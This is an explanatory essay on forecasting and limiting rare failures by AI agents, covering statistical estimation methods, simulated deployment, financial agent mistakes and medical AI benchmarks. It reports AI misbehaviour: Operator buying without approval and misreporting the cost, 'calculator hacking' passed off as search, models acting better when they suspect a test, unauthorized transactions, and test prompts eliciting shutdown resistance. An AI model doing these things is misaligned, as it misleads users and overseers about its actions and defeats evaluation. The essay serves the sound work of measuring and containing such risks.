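Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing, if there is no other evidence about it. Their calculation initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then updates on the failure-free record. By this reasoning, an agent that has run for a month without failing has an even chance of doing so for another month and a much smaller chance of doing so for a decade. Other evidence, such as a good record for similar systems,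 can improve the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

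Large fleets have since covered distances that a test program of 100 cars could not. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the self-driving company Waymo, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. Such crashes are common enough to show a difference over that distance, but deaths are too rare. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths on average over the same distance, and would more likely than not have caused none.

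The driving results suggest that testers can learn about rare disasters from milder, more common accidents. This works for cars because the same mistakes, such as braking late, cause both minor and fatal crashes. It is less certain to work for agents, because their harmless errors and destructive actions may have different causes.

### Getting more from each query

A test normally records only whether each output was acceptable. Two queries can both pass even if one has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad output and the other has a 1-in-a-trillion chance. Jones and colleagues measure those chances, which they call elicitation probabilities, and use the highest ones to forecast failures over many more queries.

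A tester can estimate the probability of a bad output for one query by running the query many times and counting the bad outputs. If the bad output is a specific piece of text, a program can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities that the language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. This takes less computation and doesn't require generating the output. Jones and colleagues mostly used this calculation.

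They then convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

ψ is the Greek letter psi, and the logarithms are natural. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22 and one half has 0.37. The score increases without limit as p approaches 1, so a forecast converted back into a probability can't exceed 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of this share will lie close to a straight line at high scores:

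log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Let Q(n) be the score that only 1 in n queries reaches. At that score S is 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b,

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The corresponding line in the paper has log n − b, which appears to be an error. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign.

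Converting the score back into a probability gives −log p = e^(−Q(n)), which equals a constant times n^(1/a). Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. This makes it possible to produce a rough forecast by hand from two measurements:

| Share of queries with at least this probability | −log p | Probability of a bad output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | Measured |
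| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

−log p shrinks by a third between the first two rows, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again in each later row. An ordinary test that ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found nothing. The minus sign printed in the formula would make the forecast for 1 in 10,000 queries about 99% instead of 0.2%.

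The worst query can also exceed the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the worst of n queries has about a 63% chance of exceeding the level that 1 in n queries reaches.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Such requests are misuse, but the same calculation applies to any output that a tester can define. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 subjects. Jones and colleagues split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployments. They forecast the highest probability in each deployment from the test set alone.

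The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the others missed by much more, so the average error was about fiftyfold. Larger test sets gave more accurate forecasts.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues found that the method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Most queries in a test are nowhere near causing a failure, so a curve fitted to all of them mainly describes the safe ones.

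They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once. This chance could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous. With test sets of 1,000 queries, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to accidents in ordinary use. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. They asked the model questions with two possible answers, one of which was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown or gaining more power than the task required. They then forecast how often a system prompt would make the model prefer the misaligned answer, using only test sets in which no prompt had done so. These forecasts were off by a factor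 of about 11 on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

The result shows that the method can work without a hostile user, but the model was only choosing answers. A model that chooses the cautious option on a two-line question may still delete the wrong folder two hundred commands into a task. The deployment queries also came from the same source as the test queries, so the experiments measured only the effect of having more queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people start using a model for something new.

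### Failures missing from the test set

Schwarzer and Niekum examined why such forecasts go wrong. They found that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error, but underestimates it when the test set lacks a rare kind of query that is much more dangerous than the rest.

This could happen with agents. Bruno Lemos's test settings, for example, pointed to his live database. Suppose 1 in 10,000 projects has the same fault. A test on 1,000 projects would have a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment across 30,000 projects would include about three. If the test included none, its ten highest scores would all come from projects with correct settings, and a line fitted through those scores would not account for the faulty projects.

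Schwarzer and Niekum built two small experiments with this structure. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a few of the prompts were designed to extract it. In the other, a program moved through a grid while avoiding hazards, and a few of the grids were unusually dangerous. They then trained each model so that forecasts from small test sets would be more accurate.

At first, the training often made models more predictable by making them worse. Since the forecasts tended to be too high, a model could match them by failing more. Schwarzer and Niekum blocked any training signal that would increase a risk. With that change, forecasts improved and the models did their main tasks as well as before. The method still needs examples of the dangerous cases during training, so someone has to think of those cases beforehand.

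Small differences in wording can also move a query from safe to dangerous. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's probability went from about 1 in a million to 19%. Testers therefore need estimates for many wordings, because even a precise estimate for one may not hold for another.

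### Making rare failures common

Estimating even one query's probability can be expensive. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, a tester needs hundreds of thousands of runs to measure it with any precision. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing samples from a source that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the standard formula. Each failure counts as

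p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the sample x under the real conditions and q(x) is its probability under the altered ones. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

Suppose a tester alters a model so that it fails in 1 of 10 runs, and each failing output is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the real one. Each failure then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the real model is 1 in 10,000. The tester can make this estimate with a few hundred runs.

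Angell and colleagues make the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that a single answer per request is a poor test. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them, but when it answered each 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

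Reichherzer and colleagues applied a similar idea to an ordinary coding fault. They trained a small model to write programs that compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. It still occasionally wrote a plain comparison, which leaks information, but so rarely that 2,000 runs typically produced no failures. They calculated how the training had changed the probability of each next piece of text, then reversed that change and kept going in the same direction, past the original model, until failures were common. One batch of 1,024 runs then contained 124 failures.

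They used such a batch to estimate the failure rate and how fast it was changing, then extrapolated back to the trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. They could measure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labeled runs. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, had earlier extrapolated in much the same way from a less safe version of a model.

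Researchers have also used these methods to estimate much lower probabilities, though on easier problems. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a small model produce a particular word or word fragment. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output, with extrapolation from the model's internal numbers, which works without finding such inputs. Both did better than simple sampling, and importance sampling did best.

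At probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, both approaches can fail badly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. The extrapolation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats parts of the model's activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu propose splitting a very rare event into a series of more common ones, such as splitting a 1-in-a-billion event into nine successive steps that each have a 1-in-10 chance. Their method was often the most accurate when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they might for someone who could lose a database, the extrapolation method could do better.

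Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*) estimated the probability of rare events by retraining a copy of the model to make them more likely. They estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, and for events rarer than 1 in 10 million their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as simple sampling. One failure they suggest estimating this way is the deletion of a production database. But they tested the method only on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and on events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether certain words appear.

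Several obstacles still make it hard to use these results to estimate failures in a working agent. An altered model must fail in the same ways as the real one. If the real agent deletes folders through two different mistakes and the altered one makes only the first, the estimate will usually leave out the second. Reichherzer and colleagues saw this problem when their models wrote whole functions, which can go wrong in more ways than a single expression. The weights also become unstable over long outputs because small differences multiply at every step, and an agent's task may take hundreds of commands.

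The tester also needs access that most owners don't have. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's internal weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full probabilities from two versions of the model. Developers and anyone running an open model have both, but a firm that rents a closed model over the internet usually has neither.

### Searching for failures

Testers can instead try to provoke failures by writing difficult cases or having a program search for inputs that make the model misbehave. This is often the fastest way to find a fixable fault. OpenAI's destructive-action test is an example.

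However, a deliberate search for failures does not measure how often they occur. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it covered the wrong inputs. Finding no failures is also weak evidence of safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs for any search to rule out catastrophic behavior, and favors methods that can estimate its probability without finding an example.

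A search for failures can contribute to an estimate of their rate if the tester records how the search distorted the sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), whose title refers to systems that work 99.999% of the time, uses the fact that language models' failures cluster in certain kinds of input. A short first round of tests identifies those kinds, later rounds concentrate on them, and importance weights correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. The more concentrated the failures are, the fewer tests the method needs. But if the first round misses a cluster, later rounds may test it even less.

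### Replaying real use

All of these methods need test queries that resemble real ones, so OpenAI takes them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues randomly sample recent conversations with an existing model, remove the model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Automatic graders then count how often the new replies contain misbehavior. The replayed coding tasks behind OpenAI's level 3 results used a version of this method.

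Unlike most safety tests, the method produces a forecast that a developer can check after release. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In 13 cases, misbehavior became much more or less common after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

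The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was underestimating "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4 overall, the simulation also did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. It did better on the kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed most, which developers most need to know about.

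Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences are especially hard to avoid with agents, because an agent's next action depends on files, websites and databases that may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased agent given access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Testing did cause harm in July 2026, when OpenAI's evaluations affected outside systems.

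Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had all of it.

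This is encouraging, but a simulation can be realistic on average and still get a critical detail wrong. If a simulation of the PocketOS task had used an API that required confirmation before deleting anything, it would have looked realistic but hidden the danger.

OpenAI has since improved the simulation. Before using it to forecast rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI tested it by simulating GPT-5.5, whose real rates it already knew. The median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation so much that the old and new figures were not comparable. Each such change interrupts the record of checked forecasts needed to trust the method.

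### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, every estimate of its failure rate based on that test will be too low, and running more tests doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its test tasks and never misbehaves in those. Then only 300,000 of three million clean runs are informative about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. If the model recognizes every test, the runs provide no evidence about how it behaves when it believes its actions are real.

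To measure how easy tests are to recognize, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from the simulated deployment. Its reasoning usually relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one while working, or change its behavior if it does. In 27% of the same study's runs designed to detect scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that somebody was testing its alignment. It never did so in the tests of ordinary coding and mathematics, although it could identify those as tests too. Suspecting a test may have even less effect on accidental deletions, because a model that confuses two folders isn't choosing to misbehave. But a model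 that suspects a test might check a folder twice before deleting it, which would make such mistakes rarer in tests than in real use.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the signs of a test, but it can't include conversations that nobody has had yet. People give a more capable agent harder jobs, connect it to new tools and supervise it less. Williams and colleagues found that changes in what users asked caused fairly small errors, at most a factor of about 2.5 for GPT-5.4. But they compared similar versions of one product, and they warn against assuming that the errors would stay small after a large change in what a model can do. Their main results also exclude Codex and business customers, who are more likely to connect a model to a production system.

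The method also has a limit on how rare a failure it can measure, which OpenAI puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The simulation therefore can't confirm a failure rate anywhere near 1 in 100 million per action, which a deployment of a million actions may require. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskiest conversations and correcting for it, as in importance sampling. They add that even this would miss a failure that becomes possible only when the agent gets a new tool.

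## Agents that spend, trade or transfer money

Giving an agent a payment card or a trading account can make new failures possible. The owner may be unable to estimate how often the agent will misuse it, but a mistake with money has an exact size, whereas the cost of three months of lost reservations is hard to estimate in advance. The owner can therefore limit each payment to, say, $500, and a payment system can enforce that limit.

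Mistakes with money are worse in other ways. A cryptocurrency transfer can be final within seconds, and no bank can reverse it. A firm that buys the wrong shares usually has to sell them at whatever price it can get. Software can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone understands it, as happened in 2012 at a firm that wasn't using AI.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight settled with the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, without admitting or denying the findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

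Knight's order router, SMARS, filled each customer's order by sending one or more smaller orders to the exchanges. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop once it had filled the order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself.

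In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if all eight servers had the new code, but a technician missed one.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. The trades moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

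Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't identify the cause, and the system stayed connected to the market while they looked for it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the flag then started Power Peg on those as well. Between about 8:01 and the 9:30 opening, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

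SMARS was conventional software that executed instructions people had written. An AI agent's mistakes are harder to predict but can accumulate just as fast. A limit on the total money at risk works whatever causes the mistakes.

The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have spotted the missed server. Catching it would have prevented this accident, but not one with a different cause. A more general protection would have been a limit on the firm's positions that automatically stopped new orders. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. Staff had to watch the positions on a screen that did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

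Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, reaching about $6.65 billion. An automatic stop at $2 million in positions would have triggered almost at once. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000.

Checking each order separately would have helped much less. Knight limited the prices of individual orders, but the limit did not apply to these 212, which had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would have let through any order priced close to the market. The damage came from SMARS sending orders repeatedly, and it had no check that compared the orders it sent with the ones it had received.

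Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without considering whether its other systems needed limits. The 2012 loss brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule, which the agency adopted in 2010 to make brokers control such risks (SEC, 2013).

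### Purchases and transfers by AI agents

The documented mistakes by AI agents are far smaller. In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, as he describes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). Fowler logged Operator in to his grocery delivery services so that it could compare prices, which also let it use the credit cards saved there. He then walked away from his computer.

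A few minutes later, his card's app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had found eggs for $5.99, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so it switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, a tip and other fees brought the total to $31.43, which Operator misreported as $19.68.

Operator should have asked Fowler first, since OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* gives submitting an order as an example of an action that needs the user's approval. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his case was not the only one. The amount was trivial because groceries are inexpensive, and nothing in Fowler's account suggests that he or OpenAI had set a spending limit.

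A year later an agent apparently gave away everything it had. According to K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), republished from the personal finance site Finder, an OpenAI employee built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X and sent its entire holdings instead. The bot itself reported the loss as about $250,000, so the amount is less certain than the mistake. The instruction to make no mistakes could not guarantee that this wouldn't happen, but a limit of, say, $100 per transfer would have stopped it.

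These two cases are weak evidence of how often agents lose money. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives a rough idea of how an early agent behaved without safeguards. In 100 tasks like those OpenAI expected from users, such as shopping and managing email, the agent made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five, which included ordering the wrong food, were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. None involved a large sum, though OpenAI gives sending a lot of money to the wrong party as an example of a severe mistake.

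OpenAI also tested whether Operator could acquire resources such as computing power on its own. In these tests, when Operator had to copy a long string, such as a Bitcoin address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and it often misread them. Bitcoin addresses include a built-in check that makes most misread addresses invalid, but a bank account number or an amount may not have one.

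### How reliably agents ask before paying

OpenAI's main protection against such errors is to have the agent ask the user before it completes a purchase. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, averaged over 20 kinds of risky action. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a separate confirmation score of 100% for financial transactions by Operator's successor.

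The table gives that score and later ones from OpenAI's system cards. The last two columns show results with and without a written policy on when to ask, from the simulated workplaces where OpenAI also measured destructive actions.

| Model | Asked before a financial transaction | Unauthorized transactions, no policy | Unauthorized transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 100% | – | – |
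| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 6.8% | 4.3% |

An agent that scored 98%, skipping the question 2% of the time, would have about a 64% chance of skipping it at least once in 50 purchases. The scores of 100% are also hard to interpret. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score as 1.00, to two decimal places and without a sample size, so its failure rate could still be several in a thousand.

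The workplace figures are much worse because OpenAI designed those tests to invite mistakes, so they don't show how often agents make unauthorized payments in ordinary use. They suggest that spending is harder to get right than deletion, since GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions in the same tests, with or without the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were also the most common violations in Rabanser and colleagues' airline customer service tests.

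OpenAI also trained its early agents to refuse the riskiest financial tasks, but newer models did not always refuse more often. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes requests, such as transfers between accounts, while two earlier versions of Operator refused 92% and 98%.

### Limits that don't depend on the agent

A bank, broker or wallet program can limit a loss even if the agent never asks for approval. It can refuse any payment that is above a certain size or would take the day's total over a cap. It can accept only payees that a person has approved, so that a mistaken payment at least goes to a known business that may return it. It can hold each payment for a few hours so that somebody can cancel it, though this helps only if somebody checks. It can also halt all activity when something unusual happens, such as a burst of identical payments. These controls work only if the agent cannot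 change their settings.

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and an error makes it pay the same $400 invoice every two seconds for eight hours before anyone notices. On another day it makes a single payment of $4,000 instead of $400. If the account holds enough money, the amounts paid out are:

| Limits in force | $400 every two seconds for eight hours | One payment of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
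| None | $5.76 million | $4,000 |
| $500 per payment | $5.76 million | Blocked |
| $5,000 per day | $4,800 | $4,000 |
| Both | $4,800 | Blocked |

The per-payment cap does nothing about the repeated error, because each payment is within the limit. The daily cap stops it after 12 payments, or less than half a minute, because a thirteenth would bring the total to $5,200. In general, if C is the cap per payment and D the cap per day, n payments in one day can cost no more than

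min(n × C, D),

which means the smaller of the two amounts. If nobody notices for k days, the loss can be at most k × D, so an error that runs from Friday to Sunday costs no more than $15,000. None of this requires knowing how often the agent fails.

If a daily cap resets at midnight, an error that starts just before midnight can use up two days' allowance within a minute. Capping the total over any 24-hour period avoids this. Ten agents with separate daily caps of $5,000 can together lose $50,000 a day, so the account needs a cap too. For the same reason, the market access rule requires brokers to limit their combined orders as well as each customer's. One drawback of a cap is that once an error has used it up, the company's real bills go unpaid until somebody steps in.

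Trading needs further limits because stopping the agent prevents new trades but leaves the firm holding its existing positions, which can keep losing money. A firm that has sold shares it doesn't own can lose more than it received for them if the price rises far enough, so a position limit restricts the size of such a position but doesn't cap the loss.

The broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' AI agents in 2026. An agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer has put there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Robinhood also notifies the customer of each trade, but if the customer doesn't see the notification, the deposit still limits the loss. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that the customer can lose the entire deposit.

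### What regulators have said

In January 2025 OpenAI barred Operator from buying or selling stocks. By the summer of 2026, Robinhood and four other American platforms were offering AI trading agents to ordinary customers, and regulators had begun to comment on these agents specifically.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers, treated AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 oversight report. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarizes FINRA's warnings that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or make decisions that are hard to trace, and that general-purpose agents often lack the knowledge for complex financial work. FINRA recommended that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where human oversight is needed. The SEC's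 examination priorities for 2026 were less specific. According to Finder, SEC examiners would assess whether firms had adequate policies for monitoring and supervising their use of AI.

In June 2026 a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended protections such as limits on funding, positions and order sizes, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades, a correlated failure that could make markets more volatile. Their letter did not cite any customer who had lost money through an agent's mistake, so it is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of actual harm.

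Arguably, stock markets already have the rules they need. The market access rule requires brokers to block orders that are duplicated, wrongly sized or beyond a preset financial limit, whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent chose the trade. A broker that complied fully would stop an agent from repeating Knight's accident.

This is a good argument, but Knight was already subject to the rule in 2012 and had concluded from its own review that it complied. The rule also exists mainly to protect brokers and markets. If a customer asks an agent to sell a tenth of their shares and it sells all of them, the order may be well within the broker's limits. Limits on each broker wouldn't necessarily prevent herding either, because thousands of agents could make the same trade while each stayed within its limit.

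The argument is weakest for consumer payments, which the market access rule does not cover. Operator's egg order came from Fowler's own account, on his own card, for an ordinary amount. It would have passed a check for oversized or duplicate orders, and a list of approved shops that included Instacart would have allowed it. When an agent sends cryptocurrency directly from its own wallet, there may be no broker or bank to check the transfer. The American fund that protects brokerage accounts pays when a broker fails and assets go missing, not when an agent makes a trade the customer didn't want. K99.1FM reports that all five trading platforms Finder reviewed leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. People who let an agent shop or send money for them may therefore have to limit its spending themselves, for instance by giving it a prepaid card with a small balance instead of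 their usual card.

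## AI systems that make medical decisions

Nothing limits the harm to a patient the way a prepaid card limits what a shopping agent can lose. Brain tissue that dies during an untreated stroke is lost permanently, unlike deleted records, which a hospital can restore from a backup.

Doing nothing is less safe in medicine than in software. A coding agent that isn't sure whether to delete a folder can usually stop and ask without causing harm, but a patient with a severe infection can die while a medical system waits for an answer. Doctors therefore distinguish errors of commission, such as prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic, from errors of omission, such as not ordering a test that would have found a cancer.

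An AI system can pass doubtful cases to a physician, but this helps only if the physician sees the patient in time. Timing also affects whether anyone can reverse a medical error. A doctor who chooses the wrong antibiotic can usually switch to another when they see the patient again two days later, but the same error may be fatal if nobody follows up.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed simulated patients much more accurately on average than generalist physicians. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, the system and the physicians diagnosed cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency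 cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense and one checks the panel's work. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it.

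In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

Nori and colleagues had another model grade each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as correct. A 3 meant the diagnosis was in the right general category but had an error that would change the patient's tests or outlook, and a 1 meant it "would likely lead to harmful care". Because a 3 and a 1 both count as wrong, 83% accuracy doesn't show how many of the other 17% of diagnoses were dangerous.

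In 100 very hard cases, MAI-DxO would misdiagnose 17 and the physicians 64. Even if all 17 of the system's errors were dangerous, the physicians would make fewer dangerous errors only if less than about 27% of their errors were dangerous. On the more typical cases, the threshold is about 38%. MAI-DxO may well have made fewer dangerous misdiagnoses, but average error rates alone can't establish this.

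A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee safe treatment, since a system can name the right disease and then recommend the wrong drug. Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, and the company plans a hospital study. None of the patients in the 2025 cases was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease in somebody who didn't have one, a mistake that can lead to unnecessary surgery.

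The comparison with physicians also depends on what help the physicians have. In the 2025 study, they could not look anything up and were right only 20% of the time. In practice, a generalist with a baffling case would usually refer the patient to a specialist.

A system with high average accuracy can also perform much worse on particular diseases. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested an agent called MIRA on 574 hospital cases covering eight diseases. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, but it identified 146 of 148 appendicitis cases (98.6%) and only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. Some of the apparent errors may come from the hospital's records, because the study compared MIRA's answers with discharge diagnoses, and a patient's notes on arrival can be incomplete. Even so, a hospital that relied on the average would substantially overestimate how well the agent diagnoses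 pneumonia.

### Measuring harm directly

NOHARM is a benchmark that measures how much harm could result from following an AI system's advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care and rewrote them so that nobody could identify the patients. They then made ten variants of each case, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

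For each case, Wu and colleagues listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians independently rated every action on a nine-point scale, where a 1 meant that taking the action could do severe harm and a 9 meant that failing to take it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the extreme rating. An AI grader compared each system's advice with the list. The grader agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

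The main comparison covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases, even though the right advice was the same.

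Wu and colleagues also calculated the harm from doing nothing, which could have been severe in 37% of cases. Following even the worst system would therefore have been safer than doing nothing. In OpenAI's test of destructive actions, by contrast, doing nothing carried no risk.

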